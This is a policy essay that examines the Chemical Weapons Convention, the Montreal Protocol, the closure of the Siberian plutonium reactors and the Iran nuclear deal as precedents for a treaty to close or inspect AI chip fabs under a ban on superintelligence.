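Governments have agreed once before to destroy a whole class of factory worldwide under inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, obliges its 193 members to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

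### From declaration to demolition

The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, part of an annex to the treaty, gives the procedure for closing plants. A new member declares every plant that has made chemical weapons since 1946, including any it has already demolished. The declaration lists each plant's owners, location, products and yearly capacity. For plants still standing, it also includes a process diagram and an inventory of buildings, specialised equipment and spare parts. The member must also report any chemical weapons equipment it has given to or received from other countries, which helps inspectors trace missing machines.

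A member state has 90 days to close each chemical weapons production plant. Workers disconnect the controls and the power, fit metal plates across the pipes so that no chemicals can enter or leave, and block the roads and railways that heavy transport would need. They may make safety repairs but may not replace process equipment. Inspectors arrive within the next 30 days to check the inventory and attach seals. Until the plant is destroyed, they can return up to four times a year with 48 hours' notice.

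At least 180 days before demolition starts, the government submits a plan that lists every item and the method for destroying it. The OPCW writes a matching inspection plan, and its Executive Council of 41 member states must agree on both plans with the government. If the government refuses to agree, inspectors monitor the demolition continuously. The government must destroy everything, including ordinary pumps and tanks that any chemical company might use.

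The Chemical Weapons Convention required countries to destroy plants that made the most dangerous chemicals within ten years of the treaty taking effect, by April 2007. It used a principle called levelling out to keep any country from feeling exposed in the meantime. Countries with the most capacity had to destroy their excess in two equal steps by the end of the eighth year, and all countries had to destroy the rest in the last two years.

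Applying levelling out to AI chips would put most of the early burden on TSMC. Nvidia's output for 2026 equals about 23 million H100s, and Huawei's would be about half a million without foreign memory or old stocks. If negotiators chose half a million a year as the common level, TSMC would give up capacity for about 11 million by the fifth year and another 11 million by the eighth, before SMIC had to close anything. Taiwan would probably refuse this schedule, though China would probably like it.

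The ten-year period is also very long given how fast AI develops. The requirement to close plants within 90 days would matter more, but closing a fab would amount to mothballing it, which can be quickly reversed.

### Conversion to peaceful use

A government may ask the other members for permission to convert a chemical weapons plant to peaceful use. If they agree, it must still destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from those of an ordinary chemical company. The converted plant may not handle the chemicals most useful for weapons. Inspectors can enter at any time and take samples for the next ten years, after which the Executive Council decides how much checking to continue.

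Members originally had to finish converting plants within six years of the treaty taking effect. Libya joined in 2004, after that deadline, and wanted to convert a former weapons plant to make medicines. The members added a paragraph to the treaty so that latecomers could convert plants too. Libya converted two of its three plants, and the OPCW was still inspecting them in November 2024.

Converting a fab under these rules would require destroying its EUV machines rather than storing them. That would give a longer breakout time than most other ways of converting a fab, but it would also delay a restart if everyone wanted one. The rule would be less effective against DUV machines, because fabs also need them for ordinary chips.

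### What happened to the 97 plants

According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), 14 countries declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. Syria declared 27 of the plants. IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute, listed the 13 countries that had the other 70, including the United States, Russia, China, India, France, Britain and Japan.

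By 2013, six years after the main deadline, members had destroyed or converted 64 of those 70 plants. Iraq, which joined in 2009 and declared five plants, could account for most of the delay. According to the United Nations, members had destroyed or converted all 97 by the end of 2018. This is a very good record of compliance with an order to destroy factories.

The weapons took longer to destroy than the plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of them. The treaty allowed extensions only until 2012, but the United States did not finish until July 2023. It spent roughly $40 billion, mostly because nerve agents are difficult to destroy without harming people nearby. AI chips would be much easier to destroy once inspectors had them, because they could be shredded.

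There seems to be no published total cost for destroying the plants. Each country pays for its own demolition or conversion and for the inspections, according to *Information About the Convention* from NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the treaty. Most of the plants were government property with no further use, so nobody had to buy out shareholders.

### Ordinary chemical plants

The treaty could not close every plant that could make a chemical weapon, because many of the ingredients have everyday uses. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a fourth category for large plants making other organic chemicals. The rules are looser for chemicals with more peaceful uses.

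| Category | Example | Main quantity limits | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | One tonne per country in total, for research, medicine and protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | For most, declare above 1 tonne a year, inspections above 10 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale peaceful uses | Phosgene | Declare above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 | 10 |
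| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | For most, declare and accept inspections above 200 tonnes a year | 137 |

The inspection numbers come from the OPCW's annual report (OPCW 2025). Roughly 5,000 sites are large enough to qualify for routine inspection, so at 200 inspections a year, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 25 years. They visit sites that handle more dangerous chemicals more often, but a company that misused its plant for a few months would still have a good chance of avoiding inspection during that time.

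There are few enough fabs to station inspectors at each one permanently. Keeping five inspectors at each of 40 fabs every day would take 73,000 inspector-days a year, about 20 times the total that OPCW inspectors spent on inspections and special missions in 2024. The OPCW's yearly budget is around €80 million, and twenty times that would be only about 1 per cent of TSMC's expected sales for 2026.

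### The inspection that nobody has requested

Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not refuse the inspection. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 votes.

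The convention's rule on challenge inspections is much stronger than the equivalent in the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States or China could block an inspection alone. The OPCW practises for challenge inspections, but no government had requested one by October 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. Naming a site may reveal how a government learned about it, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. The suspect may also demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. Nobody knows whether Russia, China or the United States would let the inspectors in. An AI treaty could have inspectors visit suspicious sites routinely, since it should probably not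 depend on governments to accuse one another.

### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 plants. Despite the civil war, other countries removed and destroyed the chemicals, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared plant.

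Syria had not declared everything. The OPCW later identified 20 incidents in which chemical weapons were used or probably used. Fourteen involved chlorine, which waterworks use as a disinfectant, so destroying weapons plants could not have prevented them. Investigators blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks and the Islamic State for some of the mustard gas attacks.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons knew early on that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was wrong. They raised 26 problems with it from 2014 onwards, and Syria amended it 20 times, but 19 of the problems were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The other members had suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021. At the United Nations, Russia had vetoed the renewal of the team that was assigning blame for chemical attacks in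 Syria.

The new government gave the inspectors access. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited more than 20 sites by May 2026. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. A United Nations official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had also disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW.

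The destruction of Syria's Assad-era chemical weapons has begun. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Writing for the Syrian state news agency, Shatta (2026) reported the first destruction of a missile in November in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today, in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he does not expect the country's declaration ever to be completely accurate. Money may also run short, because the United States has stopped funding the search for chemical weapons and their destruction, Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

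Syria's case is more discouraging for collecting AI chips than for closing fabs. The convention's procedure worked on the plants that Syria declared, and a leading-edge fab would be much harder to leave off a declaration than a store of bombs. Chips, like bombs, are small and easy to move. What Syria had kept came to light only after its government changed, and a ban on superintelligence could hardly wait for a change of government to reveal hidden chips.

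### Nerve agents tied to Russia

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. In March 2018, attackers put a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the same agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack, but Russia denies involvement.

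OPCW laboratories confirmed that the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. They identified a related agent in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, after he fell ill in Russia in August 2020. Other governments formally questioned Russia about that case but did not demand a challenge inspection.

Neither attack needed a factory, since a laboratory can make enough nerve agent to kill several people. A few hidden AI chips are much less dangerous for now, but if algorithms kept improving, inspectors would face the same problem after a treaty had removed every fab that chemical weapons inspectors face with small laboratories.

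Novichoks were also missing from the treaty's lists at the time of the Salisbury attack. Using them was already illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but nobody had to declare them by name. The members added them to Schedule 1, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the computation needed for a given AI model would fall about twelvefold in the 27 months between the attack and that change, so an AI treaty would need a much faster way to change its limits.

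### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of banning weapons without inspectors. It has banned the development and production of biological weapons since 1975, and required members to destroy any they had or divert them to peaceful purposes. It has no inspectorate, only a small support office in Geneva. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could use its veto there to block action.

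The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors, along with the United States and Britain. At about the time it signed, it was setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines but also developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who once ran one of its factories, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, said the plant could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production drive.

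In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

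Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons program sooner. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, even though their hosts had prepared for the visit. A later agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia also provided for visits to Russian military laboratories, but Russia never let the experts in. Newly independent Kazakhstan did dismantle the Stepnogorsk factory, with American help.

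Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose companies' secrets and would not catch a determined cheat, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Chipmakers would also object to exposing their secrets. The objection about cheating is weaker for fabs, because auditors can count and examine every chip that leaves the plant.

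The Soviet case also counts against relying on scientists to report a secret programme. Thousands of people knew about Biopreparat, but about 15 years passed before one of them told a foreign government. The whistleblower protection that Scher and colleagues recommend may work well in the United States, but in a one-party state it would have to overcome much greater fear.

### How fabs differ from weapons plants

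Fabs would be easier to find than chemical weapons plants. A nerve agent plant can look like a pesticide factory from outside, and some of the Syrian plants were mobile units for filling munitions. A chipmaker could not run an EUV machine from a lorry. Inspectors would also have ASML's delivery records, whereas chemical equipment comes from many suppliers. Even a Chinese fab with locally made machines needs a large cleanroom and a lot of electricity.

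The world probably has only a few dozen leading-edge fabs, compared with 97 declared chemical weapons plants, and a handful of companies own the fabs. But chipmakers are still building more fabs, while most of the chemical weapons plants had already stopped production when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force.

The forbidden product would be harder to define for a superintelligence ban than for the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspector can test a sample from a pipe for sarin, but no test of a new chip can show whether somebody will use it to train a superintelligence or to forecast the weather. The Convention defines a production plant by the chemicals that flow through its equipment. Because AI chips share production lines with other chips, a similar definition for fabs would cover either most leading-edge fabs or none of them.

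Chemical weapons plants and chip fabs differ most in their purpose. The chemical plants existed to make weapons that armies had largely lost interest in by the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making them in 1990, three years before the treaty opened for signature. AI chips are still in demand. If governments followed the logic of the chemical treaty, they would treat fabs like the plants that make phosgene, which stay open under inspection because their products have large peaceful uses.

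People who want to dismantle the fabs can answer that governments might have no chance to respond after somebody builds a superintelligence. If a company secretly diverts phosgene, the resulting attack may kill thousands of people, but governments can respond and tighten the rules afterwards. This difference is a reason to demand more than the chemical treaty does, but the treaty's success with weapons plants does not show that governments would agree to dismantle civilian ones.

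The commercial value of leading-edge chip factories would make governments even more reluctant to dismantle them. Governments could afford to demolish their chemical weapons plants at their own expense because the plants earned nothing. Leading-edge chip factories earn so much that their host countries would expect compensation. A closer precedent for that compensation would be the agreements that funded the closure of working civilian plants, such as CFC factories.

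## CFC factories and plutonium reactors closed with compensation

Two agreements closed plants that ordinary people depended on, and in both cases other countries paid. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Under the other agreement, the United States built power stations in Siberia so that Russia could shut down its last plutonium reactors.

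### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

The first version of the treaty only required rich countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Members tightened it in 1990 and 1992, so that rich countries had to stop production by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze production by 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. Every country has joined.

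Trade restrictions gave countries a strong reason to join the CFC treaty. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and agreed to discourage sales of the technology for making the gases. Taiwan's disputed status kept it from joining, but it phased out CFCs anyway to protect its trade.

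*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* lists several explanations for the treaty's success, including the small number of sources and companies' development of profitable alternatives. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the replacements. The first replacements were often hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. The treaty's members are now phasing those out too.

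### The payments to China and India

In 1990 members also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance. It pays developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of obeying the treaty. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay the two largest producers in the developing world to close their CFC plants.

| Country | Payment | Production limit in 1999 | Agreed end | Main production ended |
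|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $150 million | About 45,000 tonnes | 2010 | July 2007 |
| India | $82 million | About 22,600 tonnes | 2010 | August 2008 |

This is about $3,300 per tonne of yearly production in China and $3,600 in India. Both countries had to meet a lower limit almost every year, and the fund paid in instalments. World Bank (2013), which describes the bank's work for the fund, says China closed its capacity for CFCs and halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, nearly three years early.

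The World Bank sent independent auditors to the plants. They compared each plant's reported output with its purchases of carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, the main ingredients of CFCs, and checked that workers had destroyed key equipment in closed plants. Inspectors could check a fab's output against memory deliveries in the same way.

A later agreement on HCFCs left companies fewer ways to cheat. ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) reports that the fund promised China up to $385 million to end production by 2030. China had to retire idle capacity as well as working plants. The first $95 million covered four years, and the fund would verify China's progress before paying more, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2013). Any interest China earned on the money would count against later payments.

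China also promised to dismantle plants and not to switch funded plants to making HCFCs as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The Montreal Protocol allows feedstock production because factories use up nearly all of the gas. This exception makes cheating harder to spot, since a plant can make the same gas for legal or illegal buyers. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs that some feedstock-related CFC production goes unreported.

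### The return of CFC-11

Auditors could check only the plants they knew about. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the world's annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Governments were reporting almost no production, so somebody was probably making it illegally.

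The extra gas was hard to notice because so much was already in the air. The atmosphere held roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, of which about one part in 52 breaks down each year, or 106,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking about 54,000 tonnes a year. The total should therefore have fallen by about

106,000 − 54,000 = 52,000 tonnes a year.

With another 13,000 tonnes of emissions, the amount in the atmosphere would still fall by 39,000 tonnes. The scientists had to detect a slowing in the decline from about 0.9 to 0.7 per cent a year, and rule out changes in the winds that carry air between the stratosphere and the ground as the cause.

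A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They took measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind often brings air from China, and simulated the path of that air to estimate how much CFC-11 each area had released. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

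Nobody has firmly located the rest. Many regions had no station close enough to detect their emissions, and The Conversation (2019) recommended expanding the network. The measurements could not identify the companies responsible. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* refers to reports by *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants.

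The response worked quickly once the evidence was public. Eastern China's annual CFC-11 emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes, to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, which was below their level before the rise. Emissions there of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, which factories make alongside CFC-11, had fallen a year or two earlier. This suggests the region had been producing CFC-11 as well as using it. The emissions probably did not substantially delay the ozone layer's recovery.

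Even so, the first published evidence came about five years after the extra emissions began, and nobody identified the main region until a year later. The illegal production also left behind CFC-11 that will leak for years from products in eastern China, which may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more than before. Closing a secret fab after five years would likewise leave its chips in use.

*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, based on about 12,000 air samples, estimates that the region still released 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the treaty ended its use in products such as solvents. Legal feedstock production may explain part of this, so the emissions do not prove a treaty violation.

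### The reactors that heated two Siberian cities

The Soviet Union built 13 reactors to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Russia had closed ten by 1992 but kept two running at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk because they also supplied heat and electricity. Nearly 300,000 people depended on them, in places where winter temperatures can fall to −40 °C. The reactor at Zheleznogorsk supplied 60 per cent of the city's heat and 98 per cent of its electricity, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

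The reactors could not make heat without making plutonium. Together they produced up to 1.2 tonnes of it a year, enough for about 300 weapons. The Russian military no longer wanted the plutonium, so the two governments agreed on the goal of closing the reactors long before they found a way to do it.

In 1994 Russia promised to close all three reactors by 2000, but the agreement never took effect because the governments could not agree on who would pay for new sources of heat. A second agreement, in 1997, called for converting the reactor cores instead, so that the reactors would keep heating the cities without producing plutonium suited to weapons. The United States spent about $42.5 million studying the conversion between 1994 and 2001, but technical and political problems stalled the work.

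The 1997 agreement did set up useful checks. American monitors measured the new plutonium and confirmed that it stayed in storage, and each country inspected reactors that the other had already shut. In March 2003 the United States finally agreed to pay for coal-fired power to replace the reactors, by refurbishing an old power station at Seversk and building a new one at Zheleznogorsk. Russia would close the reactors once these stations could take over.

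The work cost much more than the first estimate of $466 million. By 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible, expected to spend $387 million at Seversk and $570.5 million at Zheleznogorsk, or about $958 million in total (*Elimination of Weapons Grade Plutonium Production*). Britain, Canada and the Netherlands contributed to the Zheleznogorsk project. *Russian Plutonium-Producing Reactors Closed* (Bunnell 2008) puts the American share at $926 million.

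GAO pointed out that Russia had little reason to control costs because the United States was paying for everything. American officials replied that relying on Russian money could delay the closures, and that speed mattered more to them than sharing the cost fairly. Seventeen organisations helped manage the work, and a dispute over the price of land delayed the Zheleznogorsk site by nine months.

Russia closed the Seversk reactors in April and June 2008, more than six months ahead of the revised schedule. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), a specialist website, reported that Russia stopped the last reactor for maintenance in May 2009 but kept the option of restarting it that autumn if the new power station was not ready. Russia shut it down permanently on 15 April 2010, ten years after the original deadline. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon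 materials* (2010) calculates that the three reactors had made 18 tonnes of plutonium since 1994. At GAO's rate, that is enough for about 4,500 weapons.

American officials proposed longer summer shutdowns and other measures that might have cut Russia's plutonium production by up to a quarter. Russia refused, saying it preferred to concentrate on finishing the power stations. A US official suspected that Russia did not want to give Americans the access they would need to check the reduction.

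### What a fab treaty could borrow

The CFC and plutonium arrangements both tied money to closure. The Department of Energy's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget* describes a "quid pro quo" plan that matched steps in shutting each reactor to steps in building its replacement. A fab treaty could similarly set up a fund that pays each time inspectors confirm that an EUV machine has left a plant.

The contract would have to specify what the owner must do. GAO reports that, in another American programme in Russia, the United States spent $96 million on a plant to dispose of fuel from old missiles, then learned that Russia had already used the fuel in its space programme. The agreements had not required Russia to hand over the fuel.

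Compensation can also encourage companies to build the factories that governments want to close. The Multilateral Fund dealt with this by refusing to pay to convert factory equipment installed after 25 July 1995. A treaty on fabs would need a similar cutoff date, preferably one before negotiations began, because TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction and might otherwise expect payment for all of them.

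The fund's rule about who gets paid would be harder to copy. The fund paid developing countries and gave nothing to CFC makers in rich countries. The same rule for fabs would probably compensate SMIC in China but not TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Rich countries accepted the rule for CFCs partly because they had released most of the gas and their companies could sell the substitutes, but Taiwan could not offer its voters either reason.

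Trade restrictions look more promising. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would already block exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside it. Taiwan's response to the Montreal Protocol suggests that such rules can influence a government that cannot sign. These restrictions would put less pressure on China, which is becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers.

The ozone treaty's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical. An AI treaty would have the same trouble with software or drug designs produced on forbidden chips, because a customs officer could not tell how they were made.

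The Siberian agreement is most useful as a precedent for the order in which to provide replacements and close plants. Russia would not leave two cities without heat, and governments would not close the fabs that supply hospitals and telephone networks before they had other chips. But waiting for replacements can be dangerous. Seven years passed between the 2003 agreement and the last closure. If Nvidia kept shipping chips equal to 23 million H100s a year for that long, it would add the equivalent of 161 million H100s, nearly four times all the AI computing capacity that companies had sold by September 2026.

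Fabs have an advantage over the reactors because they can make phone processors without making AI chips. A treaty could therefore stop AI chip production immediately and close the plants later. Inspectors would need access from the first day, and Russia was reluctant to grant access even for a plan it supported.

Governments would also have to find work for the staff. Russian officials expected the closures to eliminate 10,000 to 13,000 jobs, and GAO warned that Russia might keep the reactors open just to protect those jobs. Unemployed specialists might also have sold their knowledge to other countries. The United States and its partners already paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, such as developing cancer drugs. A similar programme for lithography engineers would be a gentler way to prevent a secret restart than Krueger's suggestion of monitoring them, and governments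 could do both.

### No substitute, and no trace in the air

Refrigerators could work without CFCs, and the Siberian cities kept their heating after the plutonium reactors closed. AI chips have no comparable substitute, because any other chip that trained models equally well would be just as dangerous and the ban would have to cover it too. The closest substitute would be a chip that can run approved models but cannot train new ones. Engineers have not shown that they can stop a government from bypassing that restriction, and producing such chips would require keeping advanced fabs open.

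The chip companies are also far more valuable. The fund paid $232 million to close the Chinese and Indian CFC plants, less than TSMC's operating profit for one day in 2026. Compensating TSMC for ten years of operating profit would cost about a thousand times as much as the Siberian power stations. DuPont could drop CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but TSMC makes most of its money from the processes that a treaty would shut down.

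Cheating would also be harder to detect. Fabs release unusual gases, including nitrogen trifluoride, which they use to clean machines, and atmospheric stations can measure it. But factories that make screens release it too, and these measurements would not distinguish a fab making permitted chips from one making AI chips. A fab's owner could also destroy most of the waste gas before it escaped. A data centre running on ordinary grid power gives off little except heat.

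The CFC-11 investigators also had the advantage of not needing China's permission. Stations in South Korea and Japan had been collecting air for years, and other scientists could check the results. Evidence of hidden AI chips would have to come mostly from satellites, purchase records and informants, which an accused government could dispute much more easily.

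## Iran's enrichment plants and enforcement by force

Payment and inspection work only while governments want a deal to last. In 2015 Iran agreed to dismantle much of its uranium enrichment programme. The United States left the agreement three years later, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the plants that Iran had expanded in the meantime. Some people who want to ban superintelligence cite those strikes as a precedent.

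Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of other uranium. At 60 per cent it comes with only two-thirds of a kilogram, and at 90 per cent with about a tenth. A country with uranium at 60 per cent has therefore done nearly all the enrichment work and needs only a small plant to finish, much as a country that already has enough AI chips can train a model without a chip factory.

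### What the 2015 agreement removed

Iran made the agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It took effect in January 2016, once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed the main steps. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* lists these steps.

| Part of the programme | What Iran did |
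|---|---|
| Natanz, the main enrichment plant | Cut its centrifuges from over 16,000 to 5,060 |
| Fordow, an underground enrichment plant | Cut its centrifuges to 1,044 and removed all nuclear material |
| Newer types of centrifuge | Removed all but a few test machines |
| Enriched uranium | Cut the stock to less than 300 kilograms |
| Arak, an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium | Removed the core and filled it with concrete |

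Inspectors put seals on the dismantled centrifuges so that nobody could use them unnoticed. At Arak, IAEA (2016) confirmed that concrete had made the reactor vessel unusable. Iran shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017). Iran took another year to clear the surplus machines and pipework out of Fordow, and IAEA (2017) verified that it had finished on time.

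For nuclear weapons, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, not counting the time to build it. Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) says the agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to 12.

### After the American withdrawal

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months.

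In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that Iran could give up the uranium and the new centrifuges but not the knowledge it had gained from them. By November 2024 Iran's breakout time was a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

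The Arak reactor recovered much more slowly than Iran's enrichment program. Nine years after Iran filled the reactor's vessel with concrete, the reactor was still under construction and held no nuclear material. The contrast suggests a fab treaty would gain more from scrapping lithography machines than from sealing them in storage, though Iran may just have cared more about enrichment.

Inspectors lost some of their access well before anyone bombed the plants. From February 2021 they could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges, so they could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, but they could still measure its uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98 per cent.

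### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet on 15 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

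The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. The White House says they "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, but US intelligence agencies were more cautious. Before the strikes, the agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, sources told Reuters (*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, Arab News, 2026). These estimates include the time needed to build the weapon, so they are not comparable with the breakout times above.

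In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. They attacked mainly conventional military targets, though Israel also hit several nuclear sites. In May the American estimate was still up to a year. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, and that it was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

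The estimate could be too short. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, said, "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," and he doubts that the remaining scientists could be sure of building a working bomb.

*Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that the strikes set the programme back more than diplomacy ever did. The strikes did leave Iran without a working enrichment plant for the first time since 2006, whereas the 2015 agreement had let it keep thousands of centrifuges. But they also left inspectors less sure where Iran's uranium was than they had been under the agreement.

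### What inspectors can no longer see

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board demanded more information. Inspectors have since returned to some undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they inspected only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before November 2026.

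The agency believes that a little over 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan. Nobody outside Iran has confirmed where the rest is. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) says most of it was in canisters about the size of scuba tanks, and that Iran had planned to move material if attacked. The whole stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

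Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium.

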